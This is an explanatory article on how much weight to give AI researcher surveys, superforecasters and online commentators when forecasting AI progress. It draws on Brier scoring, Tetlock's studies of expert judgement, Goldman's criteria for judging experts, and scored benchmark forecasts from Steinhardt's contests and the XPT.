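# How far to trust expert surveys over online commentators on the future of AI

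## What is being compared and how a forecast is scored

Surveys of artificial intelligence (AI) experts ask people who work on AI how likely some development is, or by what year they expect it. One long-running series is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), which the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016 among researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by 80,000 Hours, reports that the median respondent in the 2023 edition gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Online commentary in posts, newsletters and videos is far more plentiful. Much of it is confident, and much of it disagrees with the researchers in one direction or the other. Anyone who needs a single forecast must decide how much weight to give the surveys and the commentary.

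Forecasts about AI in mathematics can already be largely checked. In the December 2024 ESPAI, more than 1,000 published AI researchers estimated when AI would solve an open problem comparable to the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics. Their median estimate was about 2054. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI seems to have solved a Millennium problem in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted such progress. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy". If the September result holds up, the researchers' median was about 28 years too late, and Schmidt was right where Marcus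 was wrong.

### Three separate claims

Arguments over expert surveys tend to run together three claims that need different evidence:

- AI experts forecast AI more accurately than online commentators do.
- The average of many forecasts is more accurate than a single forecaster usually is.
- A survey result is a useful starting point, even when the forecasts in it turn out to be poor.

Any of these can be true while another is false. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) cites a definition of the "wisdom of crowds" on which the average estimate tends to beat the average individual forecaster, and the individuals need not be experts. This is a fairly modest claim, because it doesn't imply that the crowd will beat its best member or a different kind of crowd. If a thousand researchers share a blind spot, averaging their estimates won't remove it. The 2054 estimate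 for mathematics is probably an example.

Experts could forecast better than commentators and still score worse than someone who answered "50%" to every yes/no question. Their survey would then be a poor starting point.

An inaccurate forecast can still be useful if its errors always run in the same direction, because a reader can correct for them. Todd found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic about the previous 18 months, and that anyone who stretched their "six months" to "six to 18 months" would have done pretty well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes how defence planners could treat AI forecasts like other contingencies, preparing for them without first agreeing on the odds. This approach is less helpful to someone who needs a number.

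Researchers underestimated AI, but that does not show that non-experts underestimated it less. In Todd's comparison, the general public and superforecasters (people with top records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated it by more. The comparison covers only 18 months and does not score commentators as a group, so it cannot show whether they did better than researchers. A reader would need to know how commentators did on the same questions before trusting them over the survey.

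### Who the forecasters are

An AI expert is, broadly, someone who works in AI research, development or policy, but each study defines the group differently. ESPAI invites published authors. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated forecasting survey that began in 2025, has 339 experts from industry, academia and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg, Canedy and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). These people understand the technology, but that doesn't mean they can forecast it. As 80,000 Hours points out, a specialist in one type of algorithm can publish AI papers without much feel for trends across the whole field.

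Leaders of AI companies are experts too, but it is better to treat them as a separate group because they see the next generation of systems before anyone else and also have to raise money.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his collaborators gave the name "superforecasters" to the most accurate 2% of participants in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The company Good Judgment now certifies others. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept the status from one year to the next, which suggests that their skill is not luck. However, they earned the status mostly on geopolitical questions, and most are not AI specialists. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 put the same questions to superforecasters and experts. LEAP does too, and also polls members of the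 general public, most recently on the arrival of human-level AI, in Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Users of forecasting sites and online commentators both select themselves. On sites such as Metaculus, anyone can enter a probability, and the site scores the forecasts. Those who answer the AI questions seem unusually interested in AI. Online commentators publish views on AI's future without being selected for expertise or accuracy. The label describes how their views reach readers, and a commentator may well have credentials. Marcus, for example, is an emeritus professor at New York University, and Todd, who writes a newsletter, also forecasts for LEAP.

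80,000 Hours collected the year by which several of these groups gave a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work:

| Group | 25% chance by | When they answered | What counted as AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company leaders | 2026 | January 2025 | No clear definition |
| Metaculus forecasters | 2027 | January 2025 | Four-part test, including robotics |
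| Published AI researchers | about 2032 | 2023 | AI does all tasks better than humans |
| Superforecasters in the XPT | 2047 | 2022 | Same four-part test as Metaculus |

Some of the two-decade gap between the forecasts is surely real disagreement. But the superforecasters answered before ChatGPT led many people to shorten their estimates, and the groups were not all forecasting the same event. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist expects no major effect on labour until 2045, and both may be correct.

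### Probabilities, calibration and the Brier score

Tetlock became interested in keeping score in the 1980s, when he noticed that highly credentialed analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, which raised the question of what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). A record of past forecasts could show who was right in a way that credentials could not, provided that the forecasts were specific enough to check.

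Forecasts expressed in ordinary words are hard to score because people interpret the words differently. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner give an example in the Wall Street Journal's *How to Improve the Accuracy of Forecasts* (2015). In 1951 American intelligence called a Soviet invasion of Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a CIA analyst, took that to mean about 65%, but when he asked his colleagues, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Tetlock (2016), in *How Much Better Can We Get*, lists a range of 9% to 64% for "it might happen". The range for "a real possibility" is 22% to 89%, so a writer who uses that phrase about human-level AI by 2030 tells the reader very little.

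Stating a forecast as a number makes its meaning clear, but one outcome still cannot show that the probability was wrong. Someone who gives an event a 75% chance also gives a 25% chance that it will not happen. Readers can check a series of forecasts instead. Forecasters are well calibrated if events happen about as often as they predict, for example if the things they call 80% likely happen about 80% of the time and the things they call 30% likely happen about 30% of the time.

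Calibration is not the whole of accuracy, since a forecaster can achieve it by repeating the long-run average for every question. The usual overall measure is the Brier score, which Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, sets out as follows:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(f_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $f_i$ is the probability the forecaster gave on question $i$, $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and $N$ is the number of questions. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. For comparison, Lu cites a score of 0.149 for a human crowd in an earlier study. Some older work uses a scale that runs to 2, which doubles every score. A forecaster who says 80% and is right 80% of the time gets 0.32 on that scale and 0.16 on this one.

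An invented example shows how the score treats confidence. Two forecasters answer three yes/no questions about the coming year. The first two events happen and the third does not.

| Question | Outcome | Bold forecaster | Squared error | Cautious forecaster | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 45% | 0.3025 |
| 2 | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.0900 |
| 3 | No | 95% | 0.9025 | 55% | 0.3025 |
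| **Brier score** | | | **0.303** | | **0.232** |

The bold forecaster leaned the right way on two of the three questions and the cautious forecaster on only one, but the bold forecaster scores worse. The bold forecaster's one miss, at 95%, drew a larger penalty than the cautious forecaster's errors on all three questions combined. The bold forecaster would have scored better by saying 50% every time.

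This follows from the squaring. If an event has a true chance $p$ and the forecaster says $f$, the expected score is

$$p(1-p) + (f-p)^2$$

The first term is the uncertainty in the event, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it disappears only when $f$ equals $p$, so nobody gains by exaggerating. The bold forecaster was right two times in three and would have scored 0.222 by saying 67% each time, so overconfidence added 0.080 to the score.

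Three questions are far too few to rank anyone. Even 50 may not be enough. Lu cites a calculation in which a forecaster with a good deal of random error still beat a perfect one in 24% of 50-question tournaments. Scores from different sets of questions are also not directly comparable, because some sets are harder. A fair comparison of experts and commentators would need both to answer the same large set of questions.

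### Priors and base rates

A prior is the probability a forecaster starts from before weighing the evidence particular to the question. It often comes from a base rate, which is how often such events have happened. The superforecaster Dan Mayland talks through an example in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. The question, from LEAP, was how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040.

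A forecast based on past frequency can depend on when one starts counting. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems since the prize began in 2000, or one in about 175 problem-years (seven problems times 25 years). At that rate, the chance of solving at least one of the six open problems within five years would be about 16%. Mayland objected that the problems are much older than the prize, around 100 years on average. Counting from when they were posed gives one solution in about 700 problem-years and lowers the chance to about 4%.

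The median expert on LEAP gave 20.4% by 2030 and the median superforecaster 20.5%. A survey figure like this can stand in for a base rate as one's prior, but unlike a base rate, it summarises the opinions of people who have already taken some of the evidence about AI into account. Anyone who starts from 20% and adjusts upwards for news the respondents already knew has counted that news twice. Mayland's own figure was 40%, influenced most by a statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems.

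### Predictions that nobody can score

To be scored, a forecast needs a checkable event, a date and a probability. The wording of the event can matter as much as the forecaster's judgement. LEAP's question counts a Millennium problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which takes at least two years after publication. Mayland noticed this and gave just 2% for 2027. AI seems to have solved a problem in September 2026, but even if the solution holds up, the institute cannot accept it before late 2028, so the 2% will earn an almost perfect score. Because the forecast relied on the acceptance rule, that score will be weak evidence of whether Mayland foresaw what AI could do in mathematics.

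Survey organisers at least have to write such rules down, whereas commentators do not. Murphy and colleagues observe that public debates about AI rarely end in precise forecasts that could prove false. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, says that prominent pundits make dramatic claims without giving the conditions, the time frame or the likelihood. He considers this a fairly rational survival skill, because vague pundits keep their credibility when the world surprises them. It also makes their predictions harder to score later. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) notes that it is not always clear whether a remark was a prediction or just speculation.

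Coverage of Marcus illustrates the problem. *'It's almost tragic'* (Lichtenberg, 2025), a Fortune article from August, reported that the backlash against AI was validating what Marcus had been saying for years, "bubble or not". By that standard, Marcus is vindicated whether or not AI is a bubble. In March 2026 a programmer had AI models grade 2,218 of Marcus's claims, and no human checked the verdicts. In a forum discussion of the results, some readers concluded that Marcus had mostly been right. Others replied that the claims that held up were the safe ones, and that Marcus's biggest claim, that a crash was coming, had no date.

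None of this shows that commentators forecast badly. *Asking Better Questions* (2023) rightly points out that nobody has transparently tested the popular pundits. But the lack of a record favours them, because a commentator who has made many undated claims can point to the ones that came true, while a survey's wrong forecasts, such as the 2054 estimate, stay in print for critics to find.

When readers don't have a forecaster's track record, they tend to judge by tone, which is a poor guide. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) analysed the written reasoning of geopolitical forecasters and financial analysts. Forecasters whose justifications contained a higher proportion of uncertain statements tended to be more accurate. This is a correlation from outside AI, but it doesn't support the idea that confident writers are better informed.

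Commentators can make forecasts that others can check. The State of AI Report, an annual review, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades them in the following edition. Of its 69 predictions from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. The 48% hit rate is hard to interpret without probabilities, because it would be excellent for long shots but poor for safe bets. The report grades itself, but the predictions and the reasons for each verdict are public, so readers can regrade them.

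## Whether knowing about AI should help in predicting it

AI researchers have some advantages in forecasting AI. They know in detail what current systems can do and where they fail. Some have seen unpublished results or know what a laboratory plans to try next. Those with long careers remember which problems turned out easier or harder than their colleagues expected. Researchers who make foolish forecasts in public also risk losing their colleagues' respect, so they have more to lose than commentators who write under pseudonyms.

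That last advantage mostly disappears in a survey whose organisers publish only combined results, since colleagues won't find out who gave which answer. The other advantages are forms of knowledge, which is only part of expertise. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) defines an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a subject and the skill to apply them to new questions. AI researchers clearly have the knowledge, but they have mostly practised applying it to questions such as why a training run failed or which experiment to try next. The question of when AI will be able to do most jobs is very different, and the answer also depends on investment, chip supply, regulation and the work of many other laboratories.

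Survey authors have not always distinguished knowledge of AI from skill at forecasting. The paper on the 2016 ESPAI presented experts' predictions as crucial information and listed reasons to think that AI researchers could foresee progress. An online critic complained that it took the respondents' forecasting skill for granted, even though their answers changed massively with the wording of the question. Katja Grace, one of the paper's authors, thought the survey had pretty much demonstrated that researchers' opinions were not a decent guide to what would happen. The critic's complaint seems fair, but it doesn't show that commentators would have done better, because nobody asked them the same question in two different wordings.

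Psychologists have broadly agreed since the 1990s that expert judgement exists but develops only under certain conditions, according to Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making*. Some philosophers doubt experts in general. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues that experts judging under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be right than novices and suffer from much the same biases. This is too sweeping, since weather forecasters, for example, are very well calibrated.

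### When experience leads to good judgement

In 2009 two psychologists who had expected to disagree tried to work out what those conditions are. Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Gary Klein had studied fire commanders and other professionals whose intuition often served them well. Kahneman and Klein, in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, settled on two conditions:

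- The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues about what will happen.
- The person must have had enough practice to learn those cues, with quick and clear feedback.

An experienced fire commander can often tell that a building is about to collapse, because burning buildings give warning signs and the commander has seen many fires. A stock trader may have just as much experience, but any public information that reliably predicted a share's price would already have moved it. A person can also be skilled at one task and poor at a similar one, which Kahneman and Klein call "fractionated expertise". Weather forecasters, for instance, predict temperature better than hail.

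A one-year forecast of the top score on a benchmark, a standard test for AI systems, can meet both conditions. Scores usually rise as developers release new models, and the result is clear within months, so a forecaster could make dozens of these predictions in a few years. People differ a lot in skill at this range, at least on geopolitical questions. Tetlock reports that superforecasters were about as accurate 400 days ahead as ordinary participants were 80 days ahead. But a researcher who follows benchmark results without writing down predictions gets little practice at forecasting them, and may get less than a commentator who records predictions and checks them.

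Forecasts forty years ahead fail the second condition. A researcher who makes one at 25 will learn the result at 65, too late to use it to improve. They probably fail the first condition as well, because machines have never matched people at every kind of work, so there are no past cases to learn the cues from. Kahneman and Klein place long-term political forecasts in a "zero-validity environment", where outcomes are effectively unpredictable. AI may be more regular than politics, since the computing power that developers use has followed fairly steady trends. That is a good reason to calculate from the trends, but not to give a researcher's intuition about 2066 special weight.

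Researchers may nonetheless feel confident about such dates. Professionals often get plenty of feedback on short-term tasks, and Kahneman and Klein warn that the resulting confidence can carry over to long-term judgements, where feedback is slow, sparse and ambiguous. Even clear feedback may not reduce it. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he felt just as strongly that he understood each new candidate.

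### Tetlock's study of political experts

The best-known test of expert forecasting is Tetlock's study of political and economic predictions, which he began in the 1980s and published in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007) report in *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment* that he recruited 284 people whose work included "commenting or offering advice on political and economic trends". They answered questions inside and outside their fields. Collins adds in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that they typically had a doctorate and 12 years of experience.

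Most questions offered three possible outcomes, for example that a country's economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. Participants divided ten points among the outcomes according to how likely they thought each was. Tschoegl and Armstrong count 82,361 forecasts by 2003, while *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) gives about 29,000 predictions. The counts probably differ because each question produced three probabilities.

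Tetlock compared the experts with several alternatives:

| Alternative | How the average expert did against it |
|---|---|
| Giving all three outcomes an equal chance | Barely better |
| Well-read professionals answering outside their own field | About the same |
| Undergraduates at Berkeley | Much better |
| Simple rules that predicted more of the same | Slightly worse |
| Formal statistical models | Much worse |

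The undergraduates' results show that some knowledge helped a great deal, but the benefit of adding more ran out early. Popular accounts often miss this because they stop at the first row and conclude that experts know no more than anyone else. Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, put the point where the benefit runs out at about the level of an attentive reader of good newspapers. Beyond it, they say, doctorates, professorships and even Nobel Prizes add almost no predictive value.

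The economist Bryan Caplan objects, in Econlib's *Tackling Tetlock* (2005), that the study was unfair to experts because Tetlock left out questions they would have found too easy. Experts might have beaten chance comfortably on matters where their field has reached a solid consensus. This is a good objection to the first row of the table, but a weaker one to the comparison with simple rules, which were applied to the same hard questions and still did slightly better than the average expert. Collins offers another partial defence, that the experts were filling in a questionnaire with little at stake and probably answered many questions off the top of their heads. Respondents to surveys of AI researchers may well do the same, so this defence gives little reason to rely on those surveys.

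The better forecasters differed from the worse ones in how they thought. Tetlock called the less accurate group "hedgehogs" and the more accurate group "foxes", after an old saying that the fox knows many things but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Hedgehogs applied one favourite theory to everything and often called events certain or impossible, while foxes drew on many sources and qualified what they said. Foxes beat chance by a modest margin, but hedgehogs would have done better by giving every outcome an equal chance. Foxes were also more willing to learn from mistakes. Collins reports that after a failed forecast, they changed their views by about 59% of the amount that the rules of probability required, and hedgehogs by only 19%.

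### Famous forecasters

In Tetlock's research, forecasters with the biggest media profiles tended to do worse than their lesser-known colleagues, according to the University of Pennsylvania's page *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*. Tschoegl and Armstrong report his explanation that a combative hedgehog makes better television than a nuanced debate between two foxes. CNN Money's *Ditch the 'Experts'* (2006) goes too far in calling fame the one consistent difference between good and bad forecasters, since style of thinking also mattered. The New Yorker describes a milder finding, that pundits who gave more interesting interviews got more coverage, although being interesting was only weakly related to accuracy. Fame is therefore a mild warning sign for AI researchers as well as popular commentators, because Tetlock was comparing experts with one another.

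A hedgehog can still help people see what might happen. Tschoegl worked for six years as a bank economist in Tokyo, where his clients each consulted several forecasters. He suggests that extreme forecasters helped such clients see the range of possible outcomes. A commentator who argues for an unusual scenario can do the same for readers, even if the scenario is unlikely.

### What carries over to AI

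Tetlock's study gives little support for ignoring AI researchers and listening to commentators instead. Its participants made their living by commenting and advising, and some were journalists. They resembled today's AI commentators at least as much as they resembled the people who build AI, so the study is also evidence about commentators.

On broad, long-range questions about AI, knowledge beyond the basics probably adds little to a forecaster's accuracy. Someone who follows AI closely and understands the basics may forecast its effect on employment in 2040 about as well as a specialist in training methods. Tetlock says that even five years ahead, forecasters found it very hard to do appreciably better than chance, and those who did could not beat simple extrapolation. Specialists should have a larger advantage over a few months, because they may know about important results that have not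 yet been published.

In a chapter-by-chapter summary of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, LeCompte notes that forecasters overestimated the probability of change, and that experts did this more than non-specialists. AI researchers have recently made the opposite mistake and expected too little change, so a reader who learned from Tetlock to discount dramatic forecasts would have made their estimates about AI worse.

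The success of Tetlock's simple rule of predicting "more of the same" is easy to misapply to AI. In politics, the rule often means predicting that the government stays in power and the border stays where it is. AI capabilities have been improving quickly, so the equivalent is to predict that they will keep improving at the recent rate, which can sound radical.

### Superforecasters and intelligence analysts

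Intelligence analysts offer a partial test of whether inside information helps, because they can read classified reports. AI Impacts discusses the claim that Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, beat these analysts by 25% or 30% in a tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Most of the questions were about events between a month and a year ahead. If forecasters without classified information can beat analysts who have it, an AI researcher's unpublished knowledge may be less useful for prediction than it seems.

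The evidence for this claim is thin. The result became public through a leak to the newspaper columnist David Ignatius. The intelligence agencies never denied it, but much of the data remains classified, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

The result also does not show that a typical superforecaster beat a typical analyst. The review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* originally credited superforecasters with the win, but a later version credits "the Good Judgment Project's best-performing aggregation method", which combines many people's forecasts into one. The analysts used an internal prediction market, where participants trade on the outcome of events. Small markets of this kind seem to perform worse than a well-designed average, which could account for some of the gap.

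We also do not know whether the analysts were answering questions in their own fields. A specialist in the Horn of Africa has no special advantage in forecasting the Russian rouble. If the result is accurate, it suggests that access to secrets did not make up for a weaker method, but we can infer much less from it about specialists working on their own subject. An AI researcher who has seen an unreleased model's test scores may already know the answer to a question about next year's benchmarks, and few analysts would have been in such a good position.

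### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A layperson faced with a researcher and a commentator who disagree can try to settle the question directly or can ask which of them is more reliable. Even *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later challenge to Goldman's approach, accepts that there are good reasons to avoid the direct route, since experts' training gives them a large advantage over the layperson. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence about reliability, which apply to AI roughly as follows:

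| Evidence | An AI researcher | An online commentator |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments for their view and against their rival's | Often technical, and missing from a survey that reports only numbers | Usually public and readable, but a good writer can make a weak case look strong |
| Agreement from other experts | A survey measures it directly | Supportive posts may come from people repeating one another |
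| Credentials and appraisals by other experts | Publications and jobs, which certify research skill | Varies from none to a professorship |
| Interests and biases | Salary, shares, grants and career | Subscriptions, attention and a reputation for one view |
| Track record | Rare for an individual, though repeated surveys build one up | Often too vague to score, with some exceptions |

Commentators have an advantage on the first kind of evidence because they can answer objections, which survey respondents have no opportunity to do. Laypeople often cannot judge whether a technical argument is sound, but Goldman thinks they can sometimes notice who is winning. If one side answers every objection and the other never manages to, the first side probably knows more. But Goldman warns that quick and fluent replies may reflect only coaching or debating skill. Commentators can also choose which critics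 to answer, so they can look unbeaten without having faced the best ones.

Agreement favours researchers, but how much depends on whether they reached their views independently. Goldman shows this with probabilities. Let $H$ be some claim about AI, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for the facts that two different people believe it. The strength of their combined testimony is

$$\frac{P(X,Y \mid H)}{P(X,Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X,H)}{P(Y \mid X,\text{not } H)}$$

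Suppose each person is twice as likely to believe a claim if it is true as if it is false, and a reader starts at 50%. One believer raises the reader's probability to 67%. A second believer who worked independently raises it to 80%. But if the second person repeats the first 90% of the time, whether or not the claim is true, that agreement multiplies the reader's odds by 0.9/0.9, which is 1. The reader should stay at 67%, however many such followers join in.

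AI researchers read many of the same papers, so a thousand of their opinions are weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones. But they have some professional reason to criticise one another, and Goldman thinks this can justify presuming that scientists are partly independent. A hundred posts inspired by one popular essay deserve little more weight than the essay. Goldman also points out that a small group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent, so greater numbers alone don't make researchers more trustworthy.

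Credentials help less with forecasting than with most questions. They show that established experts judged someone to have mastered the field's methods and main findings, and in AI those experts were assessing research rather than forecasting. A doctorate is therefore good evidence that its holder understands how a model works, but weaker evidence that they can predict when a much better one will arrive.

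### Money and attention

Researchers and commentators can both gain from what they predict. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. The difference is a reason for readers to ask who paid for a report, though it doesn't prove that the company-sponsored reports were wrong, since companies may have chosen to sponsor research on more promising drugs.

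An employee with shares in an AI company benefits if investors expect rapid progress. An academic may need grants, and Goldman notes that a whole field can exaggerate the strength of its evidence to attract funding. If most researchers do this, a survey will reproduce the exaggeration. But someone whose speciality has lost ground to large language models has a reason to doubt that those models will go much further. People who work on the dangers of AI have a reason to believe that dangerous systems are close.

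Commentators need attention, and they can get it with optimism, alarm or scorn. Tschoegl and Armstrong cite research on economic forecasters in private firms, who have an incentive to lean towards optimism or pessimism to stand out. A newsletter that repeats the median of the latest survey gives readers little reason to subscribe. Commentators who are famous for one prediction may also be reluctant to change their minds, because they could lose the audience that came for it. Researchers who write for the public face the same incentives, on top of the interests that come with their jobs.

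It is hard to correct someone's forecast for any of this. Company leaders probably have the strongest financial motive to predict fast progress, yet in Todd's comparison they were only slightly too optimistic. Goldman advises preferring the less biased person when there is a clear difference, but there often isn't a clear difference between a researcher with shares and a commentator with subscribers.

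### Track records

Goldman suggests that a track record may be the best evidence a layperson can get. A layperson can assess one without expert help by waiting to see whether the predictions come true. In 2000, Goldman notes, most people could only have guessed whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a particular day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to look up and see. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must have some knowledge or method that other people lack. Similarly, a reader who cannot follow an argument about training methods can still check, a year later, whether a model passed the test that a researcher or commentator said it would pass.

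Goldman adds that one expert's good record can support trust in other people, because experts who have proved themselves can train students and vouch for colleagues. This works less well for AI forecasts, because a professor who can teach students to run successful experiments may never have made a forecast that anyone scored. But LeCompte reports that, in Tetlock's research, the individuals who did better on short-term questions also did better on long-term ones and on questions outside their own fields. That gives readers some reason to use a record of one-year AI forecasts when judging someone's view of the next decade, though the evidence comes from politics, and a forecaster who does better than others may still be close to chance.

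## What scored forecasts show about experts, superforecasters, the public and commentators

An early attempt to compare AI experts' predictions with other people's went wrong because of a misread spreadsheet. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. Armstrong and Sotala counted 62 as expert and 33 as non-expert, and the two sets looked almost identical. In each, more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Fifteen older predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. They concluded that experts were no better than non-experts at predicting the date.

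But Armstrong and Sotala's database had no column that recorded who was an expert. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, concluded that they had probably used the column for how each person reached their prediction. One of its eight labels was "expert authority", which seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on expert opinion. An expert who offered an argument therefore counted as a non-expert. Five people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the finding was a mistake.

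*Group Differences in AI Predictions*, by AI Impacts, sorts an edited version of the same data by who made each prediction. Among predictions made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for people working specifically on AGI, 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everyone else. So experts and laypeople did differ, by about half a century. This doesn't show that the experts were more accurate, because none of those dates has arrived. People who are optimistic about AI are also more likely to go into the field, so the gap may reflect who becomes an expert rather than what experts know.

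In 2015, the main worry was that experts would predict AI too early. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* guessed that drawing predictions from groups selected for optimism moved the median about two decades earlier. Most of the AI forecasts that could be scored since then have instead predicted progress too late.

### Steinhardt's benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, launched a contest to predict the best AI scores on four benchmarks as of 30 June in each of the next four years. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accuracy, competed for $5,000 per question. Steinhardt (2022) reported the first results in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MATH, a set of competition maths problems, the best score when the contest began was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice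 exams up to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. They slightly underestimated progress on recognising actions in videos and slightly overestimated it on classifying images altered to fool the system.

Timing made the MATH error look larger. The 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. If it had come out a day later, the record would have stood at about 7% and the forecasters would have seemed too optimistic. But laziness and bad luck don't fully explain the error. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict the MATH score in 2026. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the 2026 score would be higher than the one AI turned out to reach in 2022.

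Steinhardt suspected that the median machine-learning researcher would have done even worse, but this was a guess, because nobody had collected researchers' forecasts in advance. He expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did and had still thought the Hypermind forecast for MATH was aggressive. At least one person had called the benchmark pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do.

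The next year's results suggested otherwise. By June 2023 the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had registered personal forecasts the summer before, and both results fell near the middle of the ranges. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, ranked the forecasters as follows:

1. The Metaculus crowd, with Steinhardt very slightly behind
2. AI experts in the XPT
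3. Superforecasters in the XPT
4. Hypermind forecasters

Steinhardt thought the experts did better partly because they had made more effort. The poor expert predictions of the year before were remarks in hallway conversations, while the XPT experts wrote down numbers and could earn a little money for accuracy. If he's right, researchers' casual remarks, including those on social media, are worse evidence than the answers they would give in a careful survey.

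The ranking is weak evidence because it covers only two benchmarks. XPT participants were not asked about 2023, so Steinhardt compared their 2024 forecasts with a newer Metaculus forecast for that year. Second and third place therefore depended on another forecast rather than on a result.

In a comment under the 2023 article, a forecaster who had taken part in both Hypermind and the XPT said they skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did.

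### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT is a better test because experts and superforecasters answered the same questions over the same months. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts about AI, pandemics, nuclear weapons, climate change and other threats. They worked in teams through four stages, revising their forecasts and writing out their reasons. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy and good arguments. On questions that won't have an answer for decades, they rewarded participants for predicting other participants' answers.

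The experts were specialists in AI, biological risks, nuclear weapons or existential risk in general. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that only five to nine AI specialists answered the questions about when advanced AI would arrive. According to readers' comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of superforecasters. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists. About half of the experts dropped out before the end, compared with 19% of superforecasters.

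By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an outcome, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was 0.18 standard deviations, which is about the difference between a median performer and a slightly above-average one, and it was not statistically significant. So overall, subject experts and people with a record of good forecasting were about equally accurate on these questions.

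The groups differed more on AI. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. QuALITY tests whether a system understands long passages of text.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
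| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-level Olympiad result in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** | **2.5** |

The experts gave each of the four outcomes two to four times the probability that superforecasters gave it. The outcomes weren't independent, because the rapid improvement of language models lay behind all of them. The experts' real advantage is therefore probably closer to the ratio on a single question than to the odds of about 65 to 1 that we would get by multiplying the four ratios as if the outcomes were independent.

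Both groups did badly. If we treat each row as a yes/no question, the experts' Brier score is 0.58 and the superforecasters' is 0.82, while answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. This is a harsh comparison, though, because all four questions resolved in favor of fast progress. Someone who predicted that AI would pass every test would have scored perfectly without knowing anything about AI.

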